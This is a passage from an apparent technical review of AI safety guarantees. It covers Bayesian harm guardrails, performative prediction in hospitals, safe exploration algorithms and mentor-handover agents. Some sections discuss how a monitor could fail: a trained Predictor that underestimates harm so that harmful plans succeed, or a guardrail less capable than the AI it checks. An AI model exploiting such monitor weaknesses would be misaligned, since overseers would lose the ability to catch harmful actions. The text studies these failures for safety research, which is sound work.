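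If the true theory isn't included, the upper bound can fail repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and two theories that are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. In the case of harm, the true rate might be 50% while the only theories put it at 40% and 60%. The posterior then keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

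Suppose both theories start with a prior of 1/2 and the operator uses a cut-off of 0.0005. Whenever harmless trials outnumber harmful ones by at least 19, the 60% theory is excluded and the limit falls to 40%, below the true rate. After 400 trials, the chance that the limit is too low is about 17%. More data won't fix this, because chance produces larger differences between the two counts as the trials go on.

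Even a theory that is included in principle may be missed in practice, because there are far too many theories to check one by one. Bengio and colleagues plan to train a neural network to find the plausible ones. They acknowledge in the 2025 paper that it may miss some, and compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed. The guardrail must also be at least as capable as the AI it checks, or that AI might find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

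### Training a predictor to report the posterior

The 2025 paper calls its proposed system a Scientist AI because the system is meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the idea further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They consider the danger that training might produce a network that systematically underestimates harm in ways that help a harmful plan succeed.

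They propose training a network, the Predictor, to approximate the posterior given a fixed dataset. Training must never reward or select a network for the effects its predictions have once people use them. The data must also distinguish "someone wrote that the bridge is safe" from "the bridge is safe", so that the network learns to estimate whether claims are true rather than merely imitate what people write. And the network must treat its own released predictions as interventions, for the reason Ortega and colleagues gave.

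A guardrail then uses the Predictor to compare the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. The comparison is in log-odds, so it depends on the factor by which releasing the answer increases the odds of harm. A guardrail that blocks any answer that at least doubles the odds would block one that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% but allow one that raises it from 10% to 17%. The method also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which isn't true if, for example, the answer is a warning that a doctor needs.

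The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of harm by more than an acceptable amount over the whole period of use, even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised networks can be sorted into groups whose members fit the training target about equally well. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous networks within a group. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most 0.1%.

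Assuming C is finite, the proof takes only a few lines, so the theorem is only as reassuring as the estimates of C and R. Neither C nor R can be calculated in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 errors occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

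They say that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the probability could be much higher. If 1% of networks misunderstood what harms a vulnerable person, and that single misunderstanding caused all 10,000 errors, the probability would be 1%. They suggest searching for dangerous networks among those that fit the target equally well. Finding many would show that R isn't small, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is.

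The paper argues that C should be small because nothing in the training process directly favours dangerous networks. Training could still favour them by accident if the features that help a network fit the target are more common among dangerous networks. The paper therefore assumes a limit on this effect rather than deriving one from how the network is trained.

The wider safety argument also assumes that the guardrail would work well enough if the Predictor reported the posterior perfectly. This assumption could fail because many small risks can add up. If 500 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the effects add, the odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which would take a risk of 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details to future work.

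The 2024 bounds limit the risk under the true theory, while the 2026 theorem measures danger according to the posterior. In the example with three theories, a perfect Predictor would put the risk of the unfamiliar change at 0.2%. If the dangerous theory were true, the real risk would be 90%, but the Predictor would still count as accurate and honest. The paper assumes that its class of models includes a correct one and that the data eventually reveal as much about it as observation can. It leaves open whether a finite dataset is enough for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers. More computing power can bring the Predictor closer to the posterior, but the posterior itself may still be wrong about the risk if nobody has ever applied the change or anything like it.

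## Predictions that change the harm they predict

An estimate of harm can change the harm once people act on it. Suppose a hospital ward publishes the probability p that a patient will fall during their stay, and nurses take more precautions when the number is higher. All the patients are alike and get the same number, and the share who fall is

0.4 − 0.5p

Without a warning, 40% of patients fall. The ward's analysts don't know this formula; they see only the numbers they published and the falls that followed.

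*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls a prediction self-negating if people's response to it makes the predicted outcome less likely. A self-fulfilling prediction leads to a response that makes the outcome more likely, for example when doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from patients a model predicts will die.

### Retraining until the prediction comes true

The analysts first publish 40%, the fall rate in records from before there were any warnings. Nurses respond, and only 20% of patients fall. The model now looks far too pessimistic, so the analysts retrain it on the new data and publish 20%. Nurses relax a little, and 30% fall. Publishing 30% leads to 25%, and the numbers settle near 26.7%, the solution of p = 0.4 − 0.5p.

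The model is then perfectly calibrated, meaning that the share of patients it predicts will fall equals the share who do. But the risk without a warning is still 40%. If an administrator decided that the ward was fairly safe and stopped the warnings, falls would rise by half.

In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the idea of a prediction that remains correct after it is published to economists in the 1950s. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that such a prediction exists whenever the outcome changes continuously with the prediction. But retraining may not reach it. Suppose the share of patients who fall is 0.66 − 1.2p, where p is the predicted share. A prediction of 30% would come true, but analysts who started at 35% and used each resulting rate as their next prediction would go on to 24%, 37.2% and 21.4%, moving further from 30% each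 time.

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition under which repeated retraining converges. It depends on three quantities:

- ε (epsilon) limits how far the data distribution moves when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- β (beta) limits how much a change in the data alters the slope of the loss, the penalty for prediction errors.
- γ (gamma) is the least amount by which the loss curves upward as the parameters change.

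Retraining converges to a single point if

ε < γ/β

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. On the ward, with squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves every round. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any of the three assumptions fails.

### The stable point and the optimal point

They evaluate a model by its performative risk, its average loss on the data that arise when people use it. "Risk" here means prediction error, not harm. A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data the first model's use produces. It is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models.

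On the ward, the stable point is 26.7%. The average squared error when the ward publishes p is

2p² − 1.3p + 0.4

which is lowest at p = 32.5%. Only 23.75% of patients then fall, so the model overstates the risk by almost nine points. Its average squared error is nevertheless slightly lower than at the stable point (0.189 compared with 0.196), because falls are rarer and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning: the model does well partly by making the world more predictable.

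Steering lowers the number of falls here, but it can also do great damage. Suppose doctors give up sooner on patients with a high predicted risk of death, p, and the share who die is then 0.3 + 0.7p. Without predictions, 30% die. Retraining produces predictions of 30%, 51%, 65.7% and so on toward 100%. At 100%, every patient dies and the model makes no errors, so this is both the stable point and the optimal point.

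Analysts can check whether a model is stable by collecting data while it is in use and seeing whether a model newly fitted to those data does better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data give no reason to change the model. Checking whether a model is optimal is much harder, because it requires knowing how the data would change under every other model (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

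Neither point gives the risk when no prediction is made. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the original framework doesn't include the case where nobody deploys a model. The framework therefore doesn't define the effect of deploying one.

### What the data at the stable point leave open

Once the ward has settled, every month looks the same: it publishes 26.7%, and 26.7% of patients fall. Infinitely many lines fit that single point, including these four:

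| Share who fall | Effect of a higher published risk | Share who fall without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 − 0.5p | Fewer falls | 40% |
| 0.267 | None | 26.7% |
| 0.8 − 2p | Far fewer falls | 80% |
| 0.133 + 0.5p | More falls | 13.3% |

More months of data reduce the sampling error but don't show which line is correct. The engineer watching the heated tank had the same problem while the controller's setting stayed fixed.

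Two different published values are enough to identify the line. If 30% of patients fall when the ward publishes 20%, and 25% fall when it publishes 30%, the slope is (0.25 − 0.30)/(0.30 − 0.20) = −0.5. The share who would fall without a warning is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 40%. The ward published both values on its way to the stable point, so it can calculate the line from its old records if someone kept the published numbers and nothing else changed between rounds.

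It would be safer to publish 20% for a random half of the patients and 30% for the other half at the same time. With 1,000 patients in each half, the 95% interval for the risk without a warning would run from about 30% to 50%. The interval is wide because the estimate extends a line fitted between 20% and 30% down to zero. The relationship may also be curved below 20%, and nurses who read "0%" may take fewer precautions than nurses who read nothing. Withholding the number for 1,000 randomly chosen patients would avoid both problems and give an interval of about 37% to 43%.

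### Recovering the effect from logged predictions

Most models give different people different predictions. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) ask when ordinary records are enough to identify how outcomes respond to these predictions. They assume that a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns, not who appears in the data.

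Suppose each patient has a frailty score x between 0 and 1, and the share who fall is 0.8x − 0.5p. For a score of 0.5, this is the earlier formula. If the model always predicts p = 0.4x, the share who fall is 0.6x. The records then fit three formulas equally well:

- 0.8x − 0.5p, in which warnings prevent falls
- 0.6x, in which they do nothing
- 0.2x + p, in which they cause falls

A given score always comes with the same prediction, so the data lack overlap. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this happens with any deterministic model unless further assumptions restrict how outcomes depend on features and predictions. They describe three situations in which the effect is identifiable.

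Predictions may contain randomness, perhaps because the publisher adds noise to protect people's privacy. The data are then enough to determine the effect of any new model whose predictions the old one could also have made for the same people. If the noise is small, only small changes to the model meet this condition. Randomness may also be unacceptable. In lending, it would mean setting applicants' interest rates partly by chance, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently rules out.

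The model may also be overparameterised, meaning more complex than the relationship between features and outcomes. Suppose the ward's model predicts p = 0.4x², so the share who fall is 0.8x − 0.2x². If an analyst assumes that frailty has a straight-line effect, they can attribute the curve to the predictions, and only 0.8x − 0.5p fits. But the records would be identical if warnings did nothing and the effect of frailty curved this way. The researchers think a mismatch in complexity is likely with large models, but the data can't confirm that the curve comes from the predictions.

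Finally, predictions may be discrete. Suppose the ward labels patients high-risk if their frailty score is above 0.5. Patients just above and just below the cutoff are otherwise almost the same, so if 40% of those just below it fall and 25% of those just above it do, the label prevents about 15 falls per 100 labelled patients near the cutoff. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, is standard in economics. Applying the result to all patients requires assuming that the label has the same effect whatever a patient's frailty.

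All three methods require a log of the predictions. An analyst who ignores the predictions may learn that 30% of patients fall while the ward is publishing a predicted risk of 20%, expect the same rate when the ward starts publishing 40%, and be wrong by ten percentage points. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this kind of error grows with the strength of the predictions' effect on outcomes and with the difference between the old and new predictions.

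The paper tests the approach on US census data with simulated effects of predictions on outcomes. Under each of the three conditions, a model that used the logged predictions as an input still worked after the deployed predictor changed. When none of the conditions held, adding the predictions made the errors worse. The paper recommends using such results for small changes to a predictor, because results for larger changes depend more heavily on the assumptions.

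### Models that stay accurate while harming patients

Hospitals often judge a prediction model by its AUC. For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that the AUC can rise because the model is harming patients.

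In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would help. Suppose half of the patients have each type of tumour, and these are the shares who survive six months:

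| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour | All patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The model ranks patients better because those it expected to do badly now do even worse.

A falling AUC can likewise be good news. If a hospital starts giving a heart drug to patients at high risk and the drug works, they become more like the low-risk patients and the model finds it harder to tell them apart. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each case:

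| The model predicts | New policy | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad outcome | Treat high-risk patients | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| A bad outcome | Treat high-risk patients | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A good outcome | Treat patients with good prospects | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| A good outcome | Treat patients with good prospects | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

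The table applies only when the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the earlier policy treated everyone or no one, the new policy treats just one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, the harmful cases don't require extreme numbers. In simulations with treatments that help on average, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would reveal a change, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if treatment stayed the same or changed only for patients whom it does not affect, so such a model is useless for choosing treatments.

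Analysts often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model. The new version would predict 20% survival, the hospital would still withhold radiotherapy from the same patients, and 20% would survive. The retrained model would be calibrated, stable and better at ranking patients than the original was before deployment. But ten more patients in every hundred would still die within six months than under the old policy.

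Even a prediction that doesn't change the outcome can stop doctors from learning. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "operative" if it changes only how the predicted outcome comes about, as when a patient who would have died anyway dies after doctors withdraw treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Under this rule, nobody would notice if the machine improved enough to save those patients.

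A calibrated prediction can also mislead someone who doesn't know how doctors treated earlier patients. In an example from *2-Step Agent* (2026), a patient's outcome is their initial health, plus the treatment level times the treatment's effect, plus random noise. The model correctly predicts an outcome of 2 for a patient whose initial health is 1. If the average past treatment level was 1, the effect must be +1. A decision-maker who believes the average was −1 infers an effect of −1 and so withholds a treatment that would help.

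High accuracy on past patients, including those at other hospitals, therefore doesn't show that using a model will help. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' average outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is weaker evidence, because other policies may have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also found that guidance from US and European medical regulators focused on monitoring predictive performance, which would miss the harm in the radiotherapy example.

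### Confidence regions when each estimate shapes the next

Sampling error also behaves differently when people act on the estimates. If the ward publishes a number that is two points too high by chance, one point fewer patients will fall in the next round, and the next estimate inherits that error. The error in each round is

new sampling error − 0.5 × previous error

If every round has the same number of patients, the variance builds up to 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 times that of a single round. With 1,000 patients per round, the 95% margin of error at the stable point is 3.2 points instead of 2.7.

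Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derive the general version of this calculation for large samples. They first build a confidence region for where retraining with unlimited data would be after t rounds. They then widen it to allow for the remaining distance to the stable point, which is at most

B × (εβ/γ)ᵗ

where B limits the distance at the start. This extra term shrinks geometrically. On the ward, two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so B can be 1. The extra term is then 12.5 points after three rounds but only 0.1 points after ten.

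The calculation requires an estimate of how strongly the data respond to the model. If this is unknown, the researchers suggest estimating it by deploying slightly different versions of the model at the same time, such as by setting different prices in different local markets. Publishing both 20% and 30% on the ward uses the same method.

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) extend the method and test it in a simulated lending market, where higher interest rates drive away safer borrowers and so change the data for the next model. When this feedback was strong, 95% intervals from a single round of fitting contained the stable point only 4.43% of the time. Repeated retraining raised this to 92.11% even when the intervals ignored errors inherited from earlier rounds, and to 96.60% when they included those errors. When feedback was mild, a single round gave 81.98%, and accounting for inherited errors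 made almost no difference.

A similar pattern appeared with a router, a simple model that learned whether to send each question to the fast or slow mode of a fixed language model. The router picked a mode for each of five answers to a question, and the mode of the best answer became its training data, so its choices influenced what it learned next. Intervals from one round contained the stable point 84.86% of the time, compared with 98.61% for the full method.

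These regions describe the stable point, so they don't bound the rate of harm without a prediction. The ward could estimate the 26.7% rate at the stable point to within 0.1 percentage points and still not know that the rate without a prediction is 40%.

### Testing whether predictions have any effect

An operator may first want to know whether predictions change outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that the operator can run before training a model. The test randomly assigns one of two predictions to each person and compares the two groups' outcomes with a standard chi-squared test.

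They estimate the number of people needed in each group as

3.841 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two harm rates and d is the difference between them. For rates of 40% and 20%, this gives about 40 people per group. For 30% and 25%, it gives about 610.

These numbers are too low for a dependable test. The formula gives the sample size at which an average result just reaches significance, so about half of all tests that size would miss the effect. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many people. Gower-Winter and Krempl also warn about "regions of indistinguishability", where the effect is too small to detect with the people available, so a negative result there doesn't show that predictions are harmless.

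One test of the method used data from a Japanese online clothing shop that had placed recommended items at random, with the placement treated as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The full data showed an effect for men's clothing but not for women's. The effect was so small that the method detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000.

Like any comparison of averages, the test can miss effects that cancel out, such as warnings that prevent falls among some patients and cause as many among others. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge this limitation.

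### Which assumptions can be checked

Some of the assumptions behind these methods are easy to check. A log of the predictions and their probabilities shows whether there was overlap. An operator can also compare the people in the data before and after deployment to see whether the mix has changed, as it does when higher interest rates drive away safer borrowers, but this can miss changes in characteristics that weren't recorded.

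The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever people experienced before. The ward can test this by publishing the 30% prediction again a year later. If more than 25% of patients now fall, nurses may have become used to the warnings, though something else on the ward may also have changed.

The convergence condition is harder to confirm. Predictions that swing more widely each round would show that it fails, but small swings show only that the response is weak near the values the ward has published. Gao and colleagues estimate the response at those values and separately establish the limit that must hold everywhere. Data from the published values also can't confirm the formula that links observed predictions to untried ones, so testing it requires new predictions.

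Even a randomised test can miss effects on other people. Extra care for patients with high published risks may leave nurses with less time for everyone else. If the ward randomises which patients' risks are published, falls may increase in the comparison group and make the warnings look more helpful than they are. A hospital could avoid much of this problem by randomising whole wards, but it would need many wards to get a precise answer.

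## Exploring outward from actions known to be safe

An agent can learn about the harm of an action it has never tried if similar actions cause similar amounts of harm. Engineers use this idea to tune robots and medical devices gradually, starting from settings they already trust.

Suppose a machine has one dial. Its harm rate is 0.02 at setting 0 and must never exceed 0.05. The engineers also know that the rate changes by at most 0.01 per unit on the dial, a limit called a Lipschitz constant. The harm rate at a setting x units away is at most 0.02 + 0.01x, which reaches 0.05 at x = 3. Every setting up to 3 is therefore safe, including those nobody has tried.

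The agent can now move to 3 and measure again. A harm rate of 0.03 there would mean settings up to 5 are safe, and a rate of 0.01 at 5 would mean settings up to 9 are safe.

A gap between safe settings can stop this process permanently. Suppose the harm rate is above 0.05 between settings 10 and 12 but zero from 20 onward. A measurement below setting 10 that proved setting 20 safe would also prove every setting in between safe, because they are closer. The settings between 10 and 12 aren't safe, so no such measurement exists and the agent never reaches setting 20.

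The agent can even get stuck among safe settings. If the dial moves in whole units and the harm rate is 0.042 everywhere from 10 to 20, a measurement at 10 establishes safety for only another 0.8 units, so the agent can't move to 11.

Measurement error shortens each step. If the measured rate of 0.02 could be off by 0.005, the step shrinks from 3 units to 2.5. Measuring a yes-or-no harm that precisely takes about 3,000 trials, about 60 of which would cause harm. The method therefore limits the rate of harm but doesn't prevent it. It is better suited to quantities that one trial can measure fairly well, such as a temperature that must stay below a threshold.

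### How SafeOpt expands the safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm based on this idea. It looks for the action with the highest reward while never trying one whose reward is below a threshold. A low reward here corresponds to a high harm rate.

The user supplies a Lipschitz constant and a seed set of actions known to be safe. SafeOpt then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every action, including untried ones. In each round, it does the following:

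1. It computes a confidence interval for each action's reward.
2. It adds an action to the safe set if the Lipschitz constant shows that the action is safe even when a neighbour's reward is at the bottom of its interval.
3. Within the safe set, it picks out the actions that might be the best and those that might make the set larger.
4. It tries whichever of these has the widest interval.

An agent that tries only the actions that look best could get stuck, because it may need to try mediocre actions near the threshold to reach a better region.

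Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe action and eventually finds an action nearly as good as the best it could safely reach. The actions it could safely reach are those found by repeating the expansion step until it adds nothing new, so the guarantee doesn't cover actions beyond a gap. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses the same kind of benchmark for a newer algorithm.

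The 2015 tests used recorded data on film ratings and on how the muscles of rats with spinal injuries responded to electrical stimulation. A standard algorithm soon went below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt did so very rarely.

### A guarantee that depends on an unknown constant

The guarantee holds only if the confidence intervals are wide enough. In the original proof, each interval extends √β standard deviations either way, where

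β = 2B + 300γ × ln³(t/δ)

Here t is the round, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and γ measures how much t observations can reveal about the function. B bounds the function's RKHS norm, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Even if γ is only 1 and the allowed failure probability is 1%, the interval extends about 480 standard deviations in each direction by round 100. An agent with intervals that wide would hardly ever expand its safe set.

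Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, such as 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations. This makes the algorithm usable but voids the guarantee. In one of their tests, an interval of 2 standard deviations failed to contain the whole function for 27% of simulated data sets on average, and the failure rate varied widely between functions.

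Newer formulas give much narrower intervals that are still valid, but they also require a limit on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, running it 10,000 times on each. The allowed failure probability was 1% where SafeOpt used the newer formula. Final performance is scaled so that 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's maximum.

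| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Violations for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, 2 standard deviations | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm set too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm set too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

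When the norm was set too low, the average violation rate was only 0.9%, but for one function 13.4% of runs broke the rule, and the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function. With the correct norm there were no violations, but almost a third of runs never got started. Even with the correct norm, violations returned when the model assumed that the function varied over distances four times as long as it did.

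Users can't look up the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing it and found none that would turn ordinary engineering knowledge into a numerical limit. Users also can't tune the limit by trial and error, because even the first trial has to be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure in practice that algorithms relying on such a limit are safe.

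The last row of the table is Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. LoSBO takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. In terms of harm, it adds an action to the safe set if

measured harm at a tried action + E + L × distance ≤ limit

where E is the largest possible measurement error and L is the Lipschitz constant. The true harm at the tried action can't exceed the first two terms, and moving away from it can't add more than the third. If L and E are correct, LoSBO is therefore always safe, not just with high probability. A poor statistical model can slow it down but can't make it unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that it explores well, and suspect that it would fail to in some unusual cases.

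The experiments gave LoSBO a Lipschitz constant calculated from the true function, plus a 10% margin, so they don't test what happens when that constant is wrong. If the dial's harm rate could actually change by up to 0.02 per unit instead of the assumed 0.01, it could be 0.08 at setting 3. LoSBO also can't use single yes-or-no outcomes, because a harmful outcome, counted as 1, is off by 0.98 when the action's harm rate is 0.02, and no action would qualify with E that large. Averaging many trials usually reduces the error, but the limit on the error then holds only with high probability.

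*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that users don't know the Lipschitz constant or the noise limit either. It estimates the norm from the data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm, building on earlier methods such as *PACSBO* (2024). But a function could be smooth wherever the agent has been and change sharply elsewhere, so any such estimate needs an assumption linking the places the agent has visited to those it hasn't. A Lipschitz constant is easier to defend than a norm because an engineer may know from physics how fast a temperature can rise.

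### When the agent must be able to get back

The agent can return the dial to 0 at any time, but a helicopter that has crashed can't go back to hovering. If actions change the agent's situation, a harmless step can still lead to a situation the agent can't safely leave.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return. A policy is safe at level δ if an agent recalled at a random time can get home with probability at least δ. If a rover enters a crater with two exits, one leading home and the other over a cliff, and can't tell which is which, it has only a 50% chance of taking the way home, even though one exists.

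Averaging over the possibilities can also mislead. Suppose the only way home is through a door that is equally likely to be unlocked or permanently locked. A model that gives every push a 50% chance of success predicts that ten pushes will almost certainly open it, but if the first push fails, the rest will too.

Deciding whether any policy meets the definition is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter test that takes the average model and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. For the door, each push adds a 0.5 chance of getting home and the penalty subtracts 0.5, so the test gives a lower bound of zero on the chance of return. The bound is valid but far below the true chance of 0.5.

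*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined safe return with SafeOpt's way of expanding the safe set. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this approach to environments where actions have random results. It adds a state to the safe set only if the state itself is safe and the agent can safely reach it and return from it.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm that works with whole policies instead of single actions. The algorithm starts with a set of policies known to be safe and builds a model of how the environment responds. For each policy, it calculates the highest expected cost under any plausible version of the model. It adds a new policy to the safe set if it is close enough to one already there. For a fixed number of episodes, it tries the safe policies it is most uncertain about, then switches to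 earning reward.

ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, provably stays safe while it learns and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. But the proof requires a bound on the RKHS norm, so Fiedler and colleagues' criticism applies here too.

The policy changes allowed at each stage can also be tiny. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, costs and dynamics both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If a safe policy's worst-case cost is 1 below the limit, ActSafe's formula allows a new policy only if its actions differ from the safe policy's by about 0.00001 units or less. The formula is this strict because a small early change might alter everything that follows.

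For harder tasks, such as steering by camera images, As and colleagues use a practical version with a neural network. They report far fewer violations than with other methods on standard simulated benchmarks, but this result is weaker than the guarantee for the idealised version. The constraint also limits only the expected cost per episode, so a policy could meet it and still occasionally do great damage.

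*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) counts violations at every step, so a safe step can't make up for a dangerous one. The agent has no seed set and no smoothness assumption, and must discover which states are unsafe by visiting them. It must also avoid states from which every action might lead to danger, as when a driver is too close to a wall to brake in time.

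They prove that an agent which learns reasonably well in every such environment must accumulate violations of order √(ST) in at least one of them, where S is the number of states and T is the number of steps. With 100 states, a million steps and all constants set to 1, that is 10,000 times the largest violation possible in one step. In some environments, an agent that keeps violations low must have regret of order √(HST), where H is the length of an episode, even if it could have learned faster without the safety rule.

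Xiong and colleagues' algorithm bounds total violation to within logarithmic factors of √(ST) in very long runs. In shorter runs, the bound has another term that matters, which is 10 million for 100 states, 10 actions and 10-step episodes. A million steps can't produce that much violation, so the bound doesn't constrain a run of that length. SafeOpt and ActSafe can guarantee no violations because their users supply the seed set and the smoothness limits.

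### Learning from a mentor's choices

An agent without a seed set can ask a mentor (a trusted person or policy that can take over a decision) for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent sees an input in each round and either acts or asks. If it asks, it sees what the mentor does. It never learns how risky any action was.

The paper evaluates the agent by its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. This is much stricter than requiring a low average risk per round, because small risks add up over many rounds.

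Learning from the mentor requires smoothness across situations instead of actions. The paper assumes that copying what the mentor would do in a similar situation raises the risk by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant the agent doesn't need to know. If L is 0.01, copying the mentor's choice from a situation 3 units away raises the risk by at most three percentage points.

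This assumption alone isn't enough. The paper proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. The agent's extra risk over the whole run and the share of rounds in which it asks can then both go to zero. Plaut and colleagues extend the approach to environments where actions have permanent effects and the agent is never reset. They prove only that the agent's total shortfall in these environments grows more slowly than the number of steps.

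Both results compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole run, an agent that matches the mentor has about the same chance.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor when it faces something new. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees much more to lose than to gain from trying something new.

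The mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value, a weighted average of its future rewards, falls to −1 or below. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L forever, that value is at most

1 − (L + 1)p

The mentor takes over if p is at least about 0.2% when L is 1,000, or at least two in a million when L is a million.

The agent's prior covers every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on those with short descriptions. Some of these environments match everything the agent has seen but give −L forever once a certain event happens. Until the event happens, no data can count against them. In the Bayesian guardrail, theories like these could keep a harmless action blocked indefinitely. Ebtekar and Cohen use them to make the agent wary of anything it hasn't seen before.

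They prove that if an event takes K bits to describe and L is at least 2^(K+C), for a fixed constant C, the agent acting on its own will never cause that event unless a mentor has caused it first. The protection weakens each time the event happens, so repeated mistakes by a mentor could eventually lead the agent to make the same mistake.

The mentor also takes over at random times, so that the agent can learn strategies it wouldn't have tried. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. For any small ε above zero, the number of steps among the first T where the agent falls short by more than ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε).

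The mentor's share of the decisions goes to zero, but this can take a very long time. Suppose the agent values each step's reward 1% less than the previous step's. After a million steps on the schedule used in the proof, random sessions last about 230 steps, with about 100 steps between them. The mentor therefore still makes about 70% of the decisions, and its share falls below 10% only after about 50 billion steps.

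The safety guarantee may also require a very large number of safety handovers. The theorem's upper limit on their expected number is proportional to L, which must be at least 10³⁰ for an event that takes 100 bits to describe, even if C is zero. If the true environment also takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 10³⁴. The actual number could be far lower, but the theorem doesn't show that it is. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer could run the agent as defined, and that experiments are needed to find out whether a practical version can balance safety and performance.

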